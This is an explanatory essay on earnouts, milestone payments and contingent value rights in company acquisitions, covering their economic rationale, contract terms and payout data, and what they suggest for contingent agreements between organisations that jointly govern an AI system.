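# What contingent contracts between disagreeing firms suggest about jointly governed AI systems

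## What are contingent contracts, and what is a jointly governed AI system?

A contingent contract is an agreement in which what one party pays, receives or controls depends on a later event. Under fire insurance, for example, the insurer pays for the house only if it burns. Companies write contingent contracts when one wants to buy another but they cannot agree on what the business is worth. They fix part of the price at once and make the rest depend on the business's later results. Economists and lawyers have studied such deals since at least the 1970s, and courts have had to settle disputes over them.

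Organisations that share control of an AI system can face a similar problem. They may disagree about what the system can do or how dangerous it is, but still have to decide together whether to release it. They too could make part of their agreement depend on what happens later. For example, one partner might gain a veto over further releases if the system passes a stated test. Whether experience with company sales is a guide to such an agreement depends on what the partners disagree about and who is in charge while they wait for the answer.

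### Terms from company sales

An earnout is the part of a company's price that the buyer pays only if the company later meets stated targets. Firms seldom publish the details, but Dahlen (2024) found one public agreement for *Earnouts in mergers and acquisitions*, a review of 64 papers. Graham Corporation, an engineering company, bought Barber Nichols in 2021 for $70 million and promised up to $14 million more, depending on Barber Nichols's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) in 2024. Graham would owe nothing extra if EBITDA was below $8.75 million, the full $14 million if it was $11 million or more, and an amount set by a formula if it was in between.

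The metric is the quantity the parties measure, here EBITDA. The trigger is the event or figure that changes what one party owes or who is in control, here EBITDA of $8.75 million. Parties can accept the trigger and still dispute the metric. For example, both sides may agree on the $8.75 million figure but disagree about which costs the accountants should have subtracted when they calculated the year's EBITDA.

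A milestone payment is an earnout payment that falls due on a single event, such as a regulator's approval of a drug. The drug company Sanofi agreed to one when it bought Genzyme in 2011. As Quinn (2013) recounts in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, Genzyme's managers expected Lemtrada, a drug in development, to be extremely profitable, and Sanofi was less hopeful. Sanofi paid $74 a share in cash and promised up to $14 more. It would pay $1 of that if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Lemtrada final approval, another $1 if production of two older drugs met set targets, and the remaining $12 in stages as Lemtrada's sales passed four levels, from $400 million to $2.8 billion.

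Genzyme was a public company, so Sanofi owed the extra money to a large and scattered body of shareholders. The usual instrument for that purpose is a contingent value right (CVR), a security given to shareholders of an acquired public company that pays if a stated event happens in time. If the event does not happen in time, the right expires and the holder gets nothing, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *Tax Considerations and Complexities Relating to Contingent Value Rights* (2026). The sums can be large next to the cash. When the drug company Eli Lilly agreed to buy Adverum, Lilly offered $3.56 a share at closing and a CVR worth up to $8.91, of which up to $1.78 depended on US approval of Adverum's treatment Ixo-vec within seven years and the rest on its sales. More than two thirds of the highest possible price was therefore contingent. (In some of the literature a CVR means something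 else, a promise to compensate shareholders if the buyer's own stock falls.)

### Three sources of disagreement

Two firms can study the same facts and still forecast differently. Gilson (1984), in *Value Creation by Business Lawyers*, gave the standard illustration. A buyer and a seller agree that the right price for a business is one dollar for each dollar of next year's sales. The buyer thinks sales of $10 million and $5 million are equally likely, and so offers $7.5 million. The seller puts the chance of the higher figure at 85% and asks for $9.25 million. Because they have already accepted the formula, they disagree only about next year's sales, not about how to split the gains from the deal, and both will be able to see the sales figure in a year. Gilson's remedy is for the buyer to pay $7.5 million now and a further dollar for each dollar of sales above $7.5 million.

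At any fixed price between $7.5 million and $9.25 million, both sides would think they had done badly. A contingent term can give each the price it thinks fair. Suppose the buyer pays $5 million now and a dollar for each dollar of sales above $5 million. By the buyer's odds the expected cost is $7.5 million, and by the seller's odds the expected receipt is $9.25 million. (Gilson's own version is better for the seller. The buyer cannot recover any of the $7.5 million if sales are poor, and by its own odds should expect to pay $8.75 million.) In effect the two have made a bet, and each likes its side of it. *Speculative Contracts* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2005) proposed reading certain contingent contracts this way, as bets between parties with different priors, the probabilities each party holds before the deciding evidence arrives. A prior need not be sensible, and the paper names over-optimism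 as one reason why priors differ.

The case is different when one side has private information, typically a seller who knows the faults of its own business. A contingent term can still help. A seller who knows the business is sound loses little by waiting for part of the price, while one who knows it is weak would rather have the cash, so willingness to wait is evidence of quality, much like a warranty on a used car. But bets on private information are fragile, because willingness to bet is evidence too. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models two parties who begin with the same prior, hold different private information, and know what kinds of thing the other might have learned. In this model, merely discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable, since a side that is keen to bet presumably knows something. A bet that survives a long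 negotiation therefore suggests that the parties differ in something besides private information.

Researchers dispute whether most earnouts arise from sellers' private information or from uncertainty that both sides share. Quinn tested this using the estimates that accounting rules oblige buyers to publish of what they expect to pay on an earnout. If sellers had accepted earnouts because they knew good news that they could not prove, buyers' estimates should have risen once they owned the company and could see for themselves. Instead, the average estimate fell from 70% of the nominal amount to just under 55% over the first eight quarters, and Quinn concluded that earnouts mostly address shared uncertainty. However, the data run from 2006 to 2009, and the financial crisis could have lowered the estimates whatever the sellers had known. Dahlen reads the wider literature as support for the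 private-information explanation, since earnouts are more common when the target is privately held or works in a research-heavy industry. But those businesses are also the hardest to forecast, so the pattern fits either explanation.

The parties may also want different things even when they agree on every fact and forecast, and no later evidence will show that either was wrong to want what it did. A contingent term does little to resolve such a conflict and may well create one. In Gilson's example, the seller's shareholders care about a single year of sales because their last payment depends on it, while the buyer will own the business for much longer. If the old managers stay on for that year, they have reason to cut prices and spend heavily on advertising, even at a loss that the buyer will bear.

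Actual negotiations tend to mix all of this. Genzyme's managers presumably knew more than Sanofi did about the repairs to their own plants, the two companies disagreed about Lemtrada, and each wanted a price in its own favor.

### Two forms of joint governance

An AI system is jointly governed when two or more organisations hold control rights over it or its developer. A control right is the contractual power to make a class of decisions, such as when to release a product.

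In one form of joint governance, the organisations divide the decisions among themselves, so no single one holds all the control rights. TikTok's American business is an example. Since January 2026, much of it has belonged to a joint venture whose managing investors are the private equity firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the investment company MGX. Its central AI system is the recommendation algorithm, which selects the videos each user sees. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the venture licenses the algorithm from TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, and retrains it on American users' data; Oracle audits compliance with the national security terms; and a seven-member board oversees the venture. The trade magazine Chain Store Age reported that the venture also decides what content to remove, while TikTok's global organisation keeps e-commerce, advertising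 and marketing.

In the other form, a single system acts on behalf of several principals. A principal is a party on whose behalf an AI system or other agent acts. Critch and Russell (2017) give a simple example in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each wants as much cake as possible, and they hold opposite views about what colour the cake will be. They choose in advance the rule the robot will follow. Critch and Russell also have companies and states in mind. They show that the best rule may favour whichever owner's predictions come true, an effect known as priority shifting.

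The directors of a joint venture can meet, look at new evidence and change their minds, but Alice and Bob have to decide before the evidence arrives how the robot should handle their disagreement, and write that into its rule.

Critch and Russell also represent each principal's beliefs and aims separately, using probabilities for beliefs and a utility function that scores how much the principal likes each outcome. They assume that each principal already knows what the other believes and no longer wishes to revise its own view in response. This assumption, which they call critical, removes private information from the problem. It is a strong assumption for rival companies, which guard their test results.

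### Disagreement about capability and about risk

A disagreement about capability concerns what the system can do. One partner might think there is an 80% chance that, within a year, a model will be able to maintain a large piece of software without human help, while another puts the chance at 30%. As with the quarrel over next year's sales, if the partners can agree on a test, the result will support one forecast more than the other. Microsoft and OpenAI long had a trigger of this sort, an AGI clause whose terms depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. On Willison's (2026) reading, a new agreement in April 2026 ended it.

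A disagreement about risk concerns how likely the system is to cause serious harm. Suppose one partner puts the chance of a grave accident in the coming year at one in a thousand and the other puts it at one in twenty. The second estimate is fifty times the first, but both partners expect a year without a grave accident, and such a year would do little to show who was right.

Partners can agree about an AI system's capabilities and still disagree sharply about its risks. A letter about TikTok from Senator Markey's office (2026) describes how ByteDance could disguise a malicious change to the algorithm as an urgent security update. Holding every update for inspection would leave real security flaws open in the meantime, while installing updates quickly would require the venture to trust ByteDance. The senator is an outside critic with no control rights in the venture, but its directors could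 easily disagree over the same risk. Two of them might have identical views of what the algorithm does and reach opposite conclusions about updates, because one thinks sabotage is a remote possibility and the other does not.

The two questions also interact. A strong test result may make one partner keener to release a model and another more reluctant, since a more capable system can earn more but also do more damage. Private information and different aims also affect the dispute. The developer usually sees internal test results before its partners do, and a partner that needs revenue this year will weigh a delay differently from a more patient one. A contingent term should help with the part of the dispute that comes from sincere differences in forecasts, which may be the smaller part.

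### Where the comparison is strained

In an earnout, the buyer owns the company after the sale, and only the size of a further payment is undecided. If that payment is wrong, a later one with interest repairs most of the damage. An agreement over an AI system may instead transfer control: the right to release a model, to stop its training, or to hold a copy of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). If a partner wrongly publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies.

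In *M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the economic consultant Rahul Chhabra points out that after a company sale, the seller carries the risk of a missed target while the buyer typically takes over operations. This arrangement leads to many lawsuits, but both sides know who makes the day-to-day decisions. Partners in a jointly governed AI system may not know that. They may deadlock, or the partner that runs the tests may be the one that would lose control if the system passes.

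Finally, courts can enforce an earnout. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on a dispute over as much as $2.35 billion in contingent payments for Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots that Johnson & Johnson had bought. But courts are slow. Gibson Dunn's *Contingent Value Rights* (2026), a drafting guide, describes a claim of about $6.4 billion that holders' representatives brought against the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb over its purchase of Celgene. The court dismissed it in September 2024 because the holders had not properly appointed the trustee who was suing for them, and revived it fifteen months later, in December 2025, after they had corrected the mistake. Claimants who are owed money can wait that long, but partners disputing whether to release a model probably can't, since developers bring out new models every few months and the disputed one might be obsolete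 before the judgment. A judge can grant an emergency order much sooner, but would then have to rule within days on a technical question that the partners and their engineers had failed to settle. And if the more worried partner is right, much of the loss may fall on people who never signed the contract.

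## Why do firms that disagree about value make the price depend on results?

An earnout can make a sale possible when disagreement about value would otherwise prevent it. Firms can also use one for reasons that have little to do with disagreement, so it is hard to tell from the record why a particular pair chose an earnout.

### A sale that depends on approval

Suppose a company has a single product, a drug awaiting a regulator's decision. If the regulator approves the drug, the company is worth $400 million to its owner and $500 million to a larger firm that wants to buy it. If the regulator refuses, the company is worth $50 million to the owner and $100 million to the buyer. A sale would therefore create $100 million of value if the regulator approves the drug and $50 million if it refuses.

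The seller puts the chance of approval at 80% and the buyer puts it at 30%. The company is therefore worth 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 50, or $330 million, to the seller and 0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 100, or $220 million, to the buyer. No fixed price works, because the seller will not accept less than the company is worth to them and the buyer will not pay more. Their disagreement about the probability is the only obstacle. Any price between $330 million and $420 million would work if both put the chance at 80%, and any price between $155 million and $220 million would work if both put it at 30%.

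Now suppose the buyer offers $100 million at closing and another $300 million if the regulator approves the drug. The seller expects to receive 100 + 0.8 × 300, or $340 million, which is $10 million above its minimum. The buyer expects to pay 100 + 0.3 × 300, or $190 million, which is $30 million below its maximum. Both accept, and neither loses whichever way the regulator decides:

| Decision | Worth to seller | Total price | Worth to buyer | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
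|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | $400m | $400m | $500m | $0 | $100m |
| Refusal | $50m | $100m | $100m | $50m | $0 |

Other terms would let both sides gain whether the outcome is approval or refusal. If the buyer pays $90 million at closing and $360 million on approval, the seller gains $50 million after an approval and $40 million after a refusal, and the buyer gains $50 million after an approval and $10 million after a refusal.

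### How the sale differs from a bet

The same two firms could instead leave the company with the seller and bet on the regulator's decision. The buyer would promise the seller $100 million if the drug wins approval, and the seller would promise the buyer $100 million if it does not. The seller would expect to win $60 million and the buyer $40 million, each by its own odds. But the bet would create no value, and one of them would certainly lose $100 million.

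An earnout can have a bet of this kind inside it. Suppose the buyer pays nothing at closing and $450 million on approval. The seller now expects $360 million and the buyer expects to pay $135 million, so by their own estimates both do better than under the offer of $100 million and $300 million. If the regulator refuses, however, the seller has given away a company worth $50 million for nothing. Parties who disagree strongly are thus tempted to go past the terms that protect them both and start gambling. (Whether conflicting beliefs are a good enough reason for an agreement is an ethical question that becomes more pressing when an AI system has several owners.)

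Organisations that share control of an AI system could test a proposed trigger in the same way. Each would ask whether every possible result, including the one it considers unlikely, would leave it better off than having no agreement.

### When the seller knows more than the buyer

Two firms can draw different conclusions from the same information, but more often the seller has seen something the buyer has not, such as early trial data. The economist George Akerlof described the problem this can cause in a well-known paper on used cars, which Quinn applies to company sales. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, leaving the bad ones.

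The same thing happens in the approval example. Suppose half of sellers have strong data, which makes approval 80% likely, and half have weak data, which makes it 30% likely. The buyer knows this but cannot tell which kind of seller it faces. To the buyer, a company with strong data is worth $420 million and one with weak data $220 million, so it will pay up to the average, $320 million. A seller with strong data wants at least $330 million and will refuse. A buyer who understands that only sellers with weak data would accept will offer no more than $220 million.

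The offer of $100 million at closing and $300 million on approval solves the problem. A seller with strong data expects $340 million from it and accepts. A seller with weak data expects $190 million and also accepts, because that is more than the $155 million its company is worth to it. The buyer never finds out which kind of seller it is dealing with, but it doesn't need to, because it never pays more than the company turns out to be worth.

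If the buyer wants to find out how strong the seller's data is, it can offer a choice between the earnout and $200 million in cash. A seller with weak data takes the cash and one with strong data takes the earnout, so the buyer can infer the quality of the data from the choice. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because different sellers choose different contracts. If all of them choose the same contract, it is a pooling equilibrium.

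Choi (2017), in *Facilitating Mergers and Acquisitions with Earnouts and Purchase Price Adjustments*, modelled both deals in which the seller is better informed and deals in which the parties hold different estimates and cannot persuade each other. Contingent payments helped in both cases. Choi also found that when sellers have private information, they may all use the same contract, as they do in the example when the buyer offers only the earnout. An earnout between a well-informed seller and an uninformed buyer may therefore look the same as one between two equally informed firms with different opinions.

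### Why accept a bet that the other side wants?

The warning from Geanakoplos and Sebenius that a side keen to bet presumably knows something is part of a wider objection that starts from a theorem about common knowledge. Two people have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start with the same prior, and their present probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A buyer and a seller who began with the same prior could not keep openly and sincerely holding estimates of 30% and 80%, because each would have to treat the other's figure as evidence of something the other had seen.

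Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, carried the argument over to trade, with an example that repays working through. Two people, here Ruth and Tom, are thinking of betting on whether an event will happen. There is a clue, numbered from 1 to 5, and both know how likely each combination of clue and outcome is:

| Clue | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
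| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Neither Ruth nor Tom sees the clue exactly. Ruth cannot tell a 1 from a 2 or a 3 from a 4, and Tom cannot tell a 2 from a 3 or a 4 from a 5. Under the proposed bet, Tom pays Ruth a dollar if the event happens, and Ruth pays Tom a dollar if it does not. Suppose the clue is 3. Ruth knows that it is 3 or 4 and thinks the event has a two-thirds chance of happening. Tom knows that it is 2 or 3 and thinks the event has a two-thirds chance of not happening, so both want to bet.

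But Ruth should consider when Tom would say yes. If the clue were 1, Tom would know it, see that the event was 80% likely, and refuse. So if Ruth knows that the clue is 1 or 2 and Tom accepts, it must be 2. The event then has only a 25% chance of happening, so she should refuse. Ruth would also refuse after a 5, because she would know that the event was unlikely. So if Tom knows that the clue is 4 or 5 and Ruth accepts, it must be 4, which is bad for him, and he should refuse too.

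When the clue is 3, Ruth knows that it is 3 or 4, and that Tom would turn down the bet after a 4. So if he accepts, the clue must be 3 and the odds are even. Tom works out the same thing about Ruth. The bet that looked good to both is worth nothing to either, and they will not make it if they dislike risk even slightly.

Milgrom and Stokey showed that new private information cannot by itself give people a reason to trade when four conditions hold. The people are not risk-seeking, they agree on how to interpret evidence, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade, and they start from a Pareto-optimal position, meaning that no trade could help one of them without harming another.

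A company sale usually doesn't meet the last condition, because the company is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. The offer of $100 million and $300 million therefore survives the objection. Whatever the buyer infers from the seller's acceptance, it will not pay more than the company is worth to it. The objection is much stronger against the version with nothing at closing. A buyer that had found a fatal flaw in the trial would readily promise $450 million on an approval it did not expect, so the seller should question why the buyer is offering so much.

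Different priors may also explain the part of an earnout that really is a bet. Milgrom and Stokey's condition about evidence requires people to agree on how likely each clue would be if the event were going to happen, and how likely if it were not, but it lets them disagree on how likely the event was in the first place. Their theorem rules out further trade because it assumes that people have already made every trade that their original differences would justify. A buyer and a seller who have just met have not made any. If their priors differ, they could tell each other everything they know, still disagree about the drug, and each have a reason, given its own beliefs, to take the bet.

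It is harder to say how often real negotiators are in this position. Quinn suggests that sellers tend to be more optimistic and tolerate more risk than buyers, and that some may treat an earnout like a lottery ticket. Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate. A seller that claims an 80% chance of approval may privately believe 50%, and the buyer can easily test this by offering to pay on approval. If the seller insists on cash upfront instead, it may doubt its own estimate, or it may simply need the money.

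### Managers and money

Former owners often stay on to run the business after a sale, and an earnout gives them a reason to work hard that they may lack if they have already been paid in full. Kohers and Ang (2000), in *Earnouts in Mergers*, concluded that earnouts partly protect buyers of companies that are hard to value and partly act as retention bonuses for the people who work there. Quinn is sceptical about the retention explanation. American accounting rules treat a payment as wages if managers must stay to receive it, and few of the earnouts in his sample included such a payment. In most of the others, a manager who owned shares could resign and still collect. But the payment would still depend on the company's results, so any manager whose work affected those results had some reason to stay.

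The same payment weakens the buyer's incentives. If the buyer had paid a fixed price for the drug company, it would gain $400 million from approval. If it owes $300 million on approval, it gains only $100 million, so it would refuse to spend $150 million on a further trial that was certain to win approval, even though the trial would add far more value than it cost. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Information Challenges and the Use of Earnouts in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2016), Choi explains that whichever side runs the business after the sale will be tempted to steer the result in its own favor. Paying the seller in the buyer's shares reduces the temptation, because a seller who holds those shares bears some of the damage. Choi adds that negotiators often find earnouts so troublesome that they abandon them and compromise on the price.

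Firms may also choose an earnout when they agree about value, because it lets the buyer pay later. Bates, Neyland and Wang (2016), in *Financing Acquisitions with Earnouts*, treat the seller as a kind of lender. They examined 28,097 bids by listed American companies between 1988 and 2014, 2,467 of them with an earnout. Buyers who scored above the median on an index of difficulty raising money used earnouts in 12.40% of their bids, compared with 5.86% for the rest. Their earnouts were also larger, at 34.30% of the deal's value compared with 28.54% for the rest.

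A seller may be the buyer's cheapest lender because it already knows a good deal about the buyer's prospects. By the time the parties discuss an earnout, the seller's managers have spent weeks exchanging confidential figures with the buyer, while a bank would have to investigate from scratch. Bates and colleagues found that the link between earnouts and buyers' shortage of funds held after they controlled for the usual signs that a company is hard to value. They also found that parent companies selling a subsidiary were more likely to accept an earnout if they had plenty of cash. Prices were higher in deals with earnouts, as one would expect if sellers charge for waiting, but this is weaker evidence of lending than the buyers' shortage of funds, because a higher price may also compensate sellers for the risk of never receiving the payment.

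### Which companies use earnouts

Buyers rarely use earnouts when acquiring public companies. In Bates and colleagues' sample, earnouts appeared in 13.43% of purchases of private companies and 6.35% of purchases of subsidiaries, and public companies accounted for only about 2% of all earnouts. The median earnout is $6 million, but earnouts average about a third of the deal's value. They became more common over time, rising from 5% or 6% of deals in the 1990s to more than 16% at the peak around the financial crisis. Use also varies by country, and Dahlen cites one sample with earnouts in 27% of British deals and 7% of German ones.

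Kohers and Ang studied 938 completed mergers with earnouts from 1984 to 1996. About two thirds of the companies sold were private, and roughly a quarter were both private and in high technology. Datar, Frankel and Wolfson (2001), as summarised by Quinn, looked at deals from 1990 to 1997. They found earnouts in 5% of purchases of private companies and under 1% of purchases of public ones. Earnouts appeared in about 13% of purchases in computers and software but in no purchases of savings institutions. They were more common when the buyer came from a different industry, and less common in industries with many acquisitions, where a buyer can compare its target with other companies sold recently. They were also rare when the target's own managers were among the buyers. Datar and colleagues took these patterns as evidence that firms use earnouts because sellers know things about their companies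 that buyers don't.

In *Earnouts*, Cain, Denis and Denis (2011) found that earnout contracts vary greatly in size, length and metrics, and concluded that firms choose the terms to limit both uncertainty about value and the temptation to behave badly after the sale. In their sample, 3.9% of deals had earnouts. Private companies accepted larger earnouts than public companies did, and the measuring period was longer where more time would help to settle what the company was worth.

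### How buyers fare

Most studies of whether earnouts are good for buyers measure how much more the buyer's shares rise when it announces the deal than the market's movement would predict. Kohers and Ang found a rise of 2.20% over two days for buyers that used earnouts, compared with 1.80% for those that paid cash and 1.13% for those that paid in shares, and the gains did not reverse over the next three years. The advantage over cash is modest, about $4 million for a buyer worth $1 billion.

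Barbopoulos and Danbolt (2021), in *The real effects of earnout contracts in M&As*, studied a much larger sample of 31,214 purchases of unlisted companies by British and American buyers between 1986 and 2016. Buyers that used earnouts gained 1.57 percentage points on average, again more than buyers that paid entirely in cash, but less than those that paid in shares. Shares probably ranked differently because the sample excluded purchases of listed companies, where investors have traditionally reacted badly to payment in shares.

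They also found that buyers gained most when the earnout made up about 30% of the price. Firms already choose close to that share on average, so the finding gives them little reason to change.

None of this proves that the earnout caused the gain, since firms that write earnouts may be better at acquisitions anyway. Barbopoulos and Danbolt tried to account for this by matching each earnout deal with a similar deal that lacked one, and the advantage remained. They also used the accounting rule behind Quinn's data, which took effect for American buyers in 2009, and found higher gains once buyers came under its closer scrutiny. But the rule arrived during the financial crisis, when scarce credit made earnouts unusually common, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the rule.

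### Can the evidence separate disagreement from private information?

Data on earnouts can only slightly help distinguish disagreement about a company's value from one side knowing more than the other. The use of earnouts for private companies, research-heavy companies and targets in industries the buyer does not know fits either explanation. Their rarity when managers join the buyers is also ambiguous, because people who have run a company together are likely to share both its secrets and a view of its future. Matching companies by size and industry does not help either, because the databases do not record what each side thought of the company's chances.

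Quinn's test comes closest, since it follows what buyers learned after the sale, but Choi's model weakens the conclusion. Quinn expected buyers' average estimate to rise after the sale if sellers were signalling good news by accepting an earnout. If strong and weak sellers all accept the same earnout, there is no reason to expect that rise. There is also no reason to expect it if the signal works perfectly, because the buyer will have raised its estimate as soon as the seller accepted.

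The details of the test even suggest that some sellers knew about problems that the buyers were unaware of. Quinn's final sample was 56 deals from 2009. Where buyer and seller came from the same industry, the average estimate fell from 69.3% of the full amount to 61.8% over two years, a change small enough to be due to chance. Where they came from different industries, it fell from 71.1% to 40.3%. Buyers from a different industry knew least at the start. Some may have discovered such problems after the deal, or they may have been bad at forecasting in a field that was new to them.

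The pharmaceutical and chemical deals look more like the approval example. Earnouts in that sector averaged 68.5% of the total price, and buyers expected to pay 51.3% of the possible amount at the outset and 51.8% two years later. We would expect such stable estimates if the buyers' forecasts were reasonable and the sellers were hiding nothing, but there were only six such targets. The accounting rules also cover only the buyer's estimate, and most sellers are private companies that publish very little, so the researchers in these studies could not compare the two sides' forecasts for the same deal.

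## How are the terms written, and how often do they pay?

When a buyer and a seller let later results decide part of the price, they must define those results. They choose a metric, a threshold, a measurement period, and a payment schedule. They also decide who will run the business in the meantime, how hard that party must try, what the other side may inspect, and who will settle disputes about the figures.

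### Revenue, profit or a regulator's decision

Revenue is the easiest metric to calculate after a business is sold, because sharing an office or a finance department with the buyer doesn't affect it. But the business can raise its revenue by selling at a loss. Profit is closer to what the buyer cares about, since unprofitable sales lower it, but it depends on which costs the accountants charge to the business.

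Suppose a software company has revenue of $20 million and costs of $16 million, and its former owners will receive another payment if profit reaches $3.5 million. The buyer closes the company's finance department, which cost $400,000 a year, and moves its work to headquarters. Like the buyer's other subsidiaries, the company must now pay headquarters 5% of its revenue, or $1 million. Profit falls from $4 million to $3.4 million and the former owners don't get the additional payment, even though customers are buying as much as before and nobody has cheated.

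A revenue target would have protected the sellers, so sellers have good reason to prefer one when the buyer will run the business. But the old managers could have reached a revenue target of $22 million by selling an extra $2 million of software that cost $3 million to deliver. Buyers therefore have good reason to insist on a profit target when the old managers will run the business.

Even revenue can be ambiguous. Bristol Myers Squibb (2026) reported in a quarterly filing that its gross product sales had fallen by 18% in a year, to $18.2 billion, while its net sales had risen by 6%, to $12.6 billion. Rebates, discounts and returns, which make up the difference, had shrunk from 46% of gross sales to 30%, mainly because the company had cut the list price of one drug, Eliquis. These changes would have hurt a seller whose earnout depended on gross sales but helped one whose earnout depended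 on net sales. Contracts that use net sales therefore need a list of permitted deductions, and the parties can end up arguing over whether each new tax or pricing rule belongs on it.

Tying payment to a regulator's decision avoids most of the accounting, because an outside body announces the decision publicly. The parties still have to specify the drug, the disease and the route to approval, and an approved drug may sell badly. Gibson Dunn surveyed the 19 CVR agreements from purchases of listed drug companies for $1 billion to $25 billion between 2015 and mid-2026. Of their 31 milestones, 15 were regulatory approvals and five were net sales targets. Another four required only that the company file an application or that the regulator accept it for review. These milestones are easier to reach and harder to manipulate, but the buyer pays before anyone knows whether it will have a drug to sell.

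### The threshold and the payment schedule

A threshold helps settle a disagreement only if it lies between the two forecasts. If the buyer expects revenue of $10 million and the seller expects $14 million, a threshold of $8 million only delays part of the price, because both expect revenue to exceed it. With a threshold of $12 million, the result will show which forecast was closer. But the parties choose the threshold for the business as it stands on the day of the sale. If the buyer later moves one product into another division, $12 million becomes much harder to reach, so the contract needs a rule for adjusting the threshold.

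The parties must also decide what to pay for results just below the threshold. Graham agreed to pay up to $14 million more for Barber Nichols, using a formula for EBITDA between $8.75 million and $11 million. If the payment rises evenly across that range, a $100,000 error in the accounts changes it by about $620,000. If Graham had instead promised the full $14 million at $11 million of EBITDA and nothing below, overstating a true figure of $10.95 million by $100,000 would raise the payment from zero to $14 million.

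A sliding payment therefore limits what either side can gain by shading the figures, though a payment that changes by more than $6 for each dollar of profit is still a temptation. It also gives the seller a reason to keep working after the top target can no longer be reached. But almost every disputed expense changes the payment, which gives the two sides more to argue about. With an all-or-nothing trigger, most accounting disputes would not change the payment, because most results are not close to the threshold.

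Some events, such as a regulator's approval of a drug, either happen or do not. The parties can then divide the money among several events, and most of the agreements in Gibson Dunn's survey pay separately for each milestone. Control over an AI system may be similarly hard to divide, because a partner either can or cannot block a release.

### The measurement period

The length of an earnout depends on how quickly the evidence becomes available. Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026) summarises a study of more than 2,300 deals by SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents sellers after a sale. Earnouts of one to two years were the most common, at 38%, while 23% lasted a year or less and 20% two to three years.

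A longer period provides more evidence, but also more chance of a recession or another event unrelated to the original disagreement. It also discourages the buyer from merging the business with its own, because merged accounts make the metric hard to calculate. A shorter period ends the uncertainty sooner but makes timing more important, since an order that arrives on January 2 instead of December 30 may not count.

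If a regulatory milestone has a fixed end date, late approval counts as failure. Gibson Dunn's model clause for sellers extends the deadline to cover delays outside the company's reasonable control, such as a government shutdown. Its model clause for buyers allows no extension, so the buyer knows exactly when its obligation will end.

### Running the business and checking the result

Buyers usually want to run what they have bought, since many of the expected savings come from combining it with what they already own. Leaving the old managers in charge until the earnout ends would delay those savings. Either way, the side in charge is tempted to steer the result in its own favor, as Choi describes.

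The usual compromise is to give the buyer control and add an efforts clause. Sixteen of the 19 agreements in Gibson Dunn's survey had one, and ten of those required the buyer to ignore the cost of the milestone payment when deciding how much effort to put into a drug. Without that wording, a buyer could treat the payment as a reason to abandon the drug. Efforts clauses cover neglect that no list of specific duties could, but they use words like "diligent" and "reasonable" that courts have to interpret, as they did with the Auris milestones.

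Sellers also need a way to find out whether the buyer has kept its promise. Most of the agreements contain only a general commitment about books and records. A few require the buyer to report its progress, and audit rights are rare. Buyers have reasons to resist giving access, since the records may contain trade secrets and the seller may be preparing a lawsuit.

If the two sides still disagree about the result, the contract may send them to an expert or an arbitrator. An expert is typically an accountant who recalculates a particular figure, which is quick and cheap. An arbitrator is more like a private judge and can also decide whether someone broke the contract. The parties may then fight over which of the two they agreed to. Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers' $450 Million Earnout Pay Fight Sent to Arbitrator* (2025) describes such a case, arising from Bristol Myers Squibb's 2016 purchase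 of Padlock Therapeutics. A Delaware judge had to decide who should determine whether a drug qualified for milestone payments, and chose arbitration partly because the contract distinguished an "expert" from an "arbitrator" elsewhere.

### How often earnouts pay

Earnouts have become more common but usually pay much less than the maximum. According to SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026), 24% of private-company sales outside the life sciences included an earnout in 2025, compared with 17% from 2014 to 2022. The share was 30% for deals worth up to $50 million and 6% for those above $750 million. Among biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, it was 78%.

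The payment figures outside the life sciences come from a smaller sample of 100 deals that closed between 2021 and mid-2024 and whose earnouts had fallen due. Buyers paid something in 59% of them, but only 21% of the maximum dollars. As the maximum was just over $3.6 billion, sellers received roughly $760 million. SRS Acquiom's *2024 M&A Claims Insights Report* (2024) also gives the share of the maximum that sellers received in each deal:

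| Deals | Average share paid | Median share paid |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 35% | 14% |
| Those that paid something | 56% | 52% |
| Those that paid something, worth up to $50 million | 54% | 43% |
| Those that paid something, worth more than $50 million | 58% | 67% |

The average earnout paid 35% of its maximum, but buyers paid only 21% of the combined maximum across all earnouts. Larger earnouts must therefore have tended to pay a smaller share of their maximum.

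In the life sciences, companies met 22% of the milestones that had come due, and buyers paid 19% of the dollars due. According to SRS Acquiom's *M&A Undisclosed Liability Claims and Earnout Achievement* (2025), the dollar figure covers 128 deals with $38.4 billion due by mid-2025, so sellers received about $7.3 billion.

SRS Acquiom helps sellers collect earnouts, so a gloomy picture of them helps it attract clients. However, it handles earnouts after the sale and sees payments that the parties never publish, so its figures are probably better than any an outsider could assemble. The choice of deals is a bigger concern, because a company with many shareholders is more likely to hire a representative than one with a single owner. The 100 deals also include some from 2021 and early 2022, when prices were unusually high, and exclude earnouts still in dispute.

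### Why low payment does not prove failure

In the example of the drug company awaiting approval, the buyer put the chance of approval at 30%. If a hundred pairs of firms signed that contract and the buyers were right, about 30 sellers would collect the later payment, so buyers would pay only about 30% of the maximum. Yet none of the contracts would have left either side worse off than if there had been no sale.

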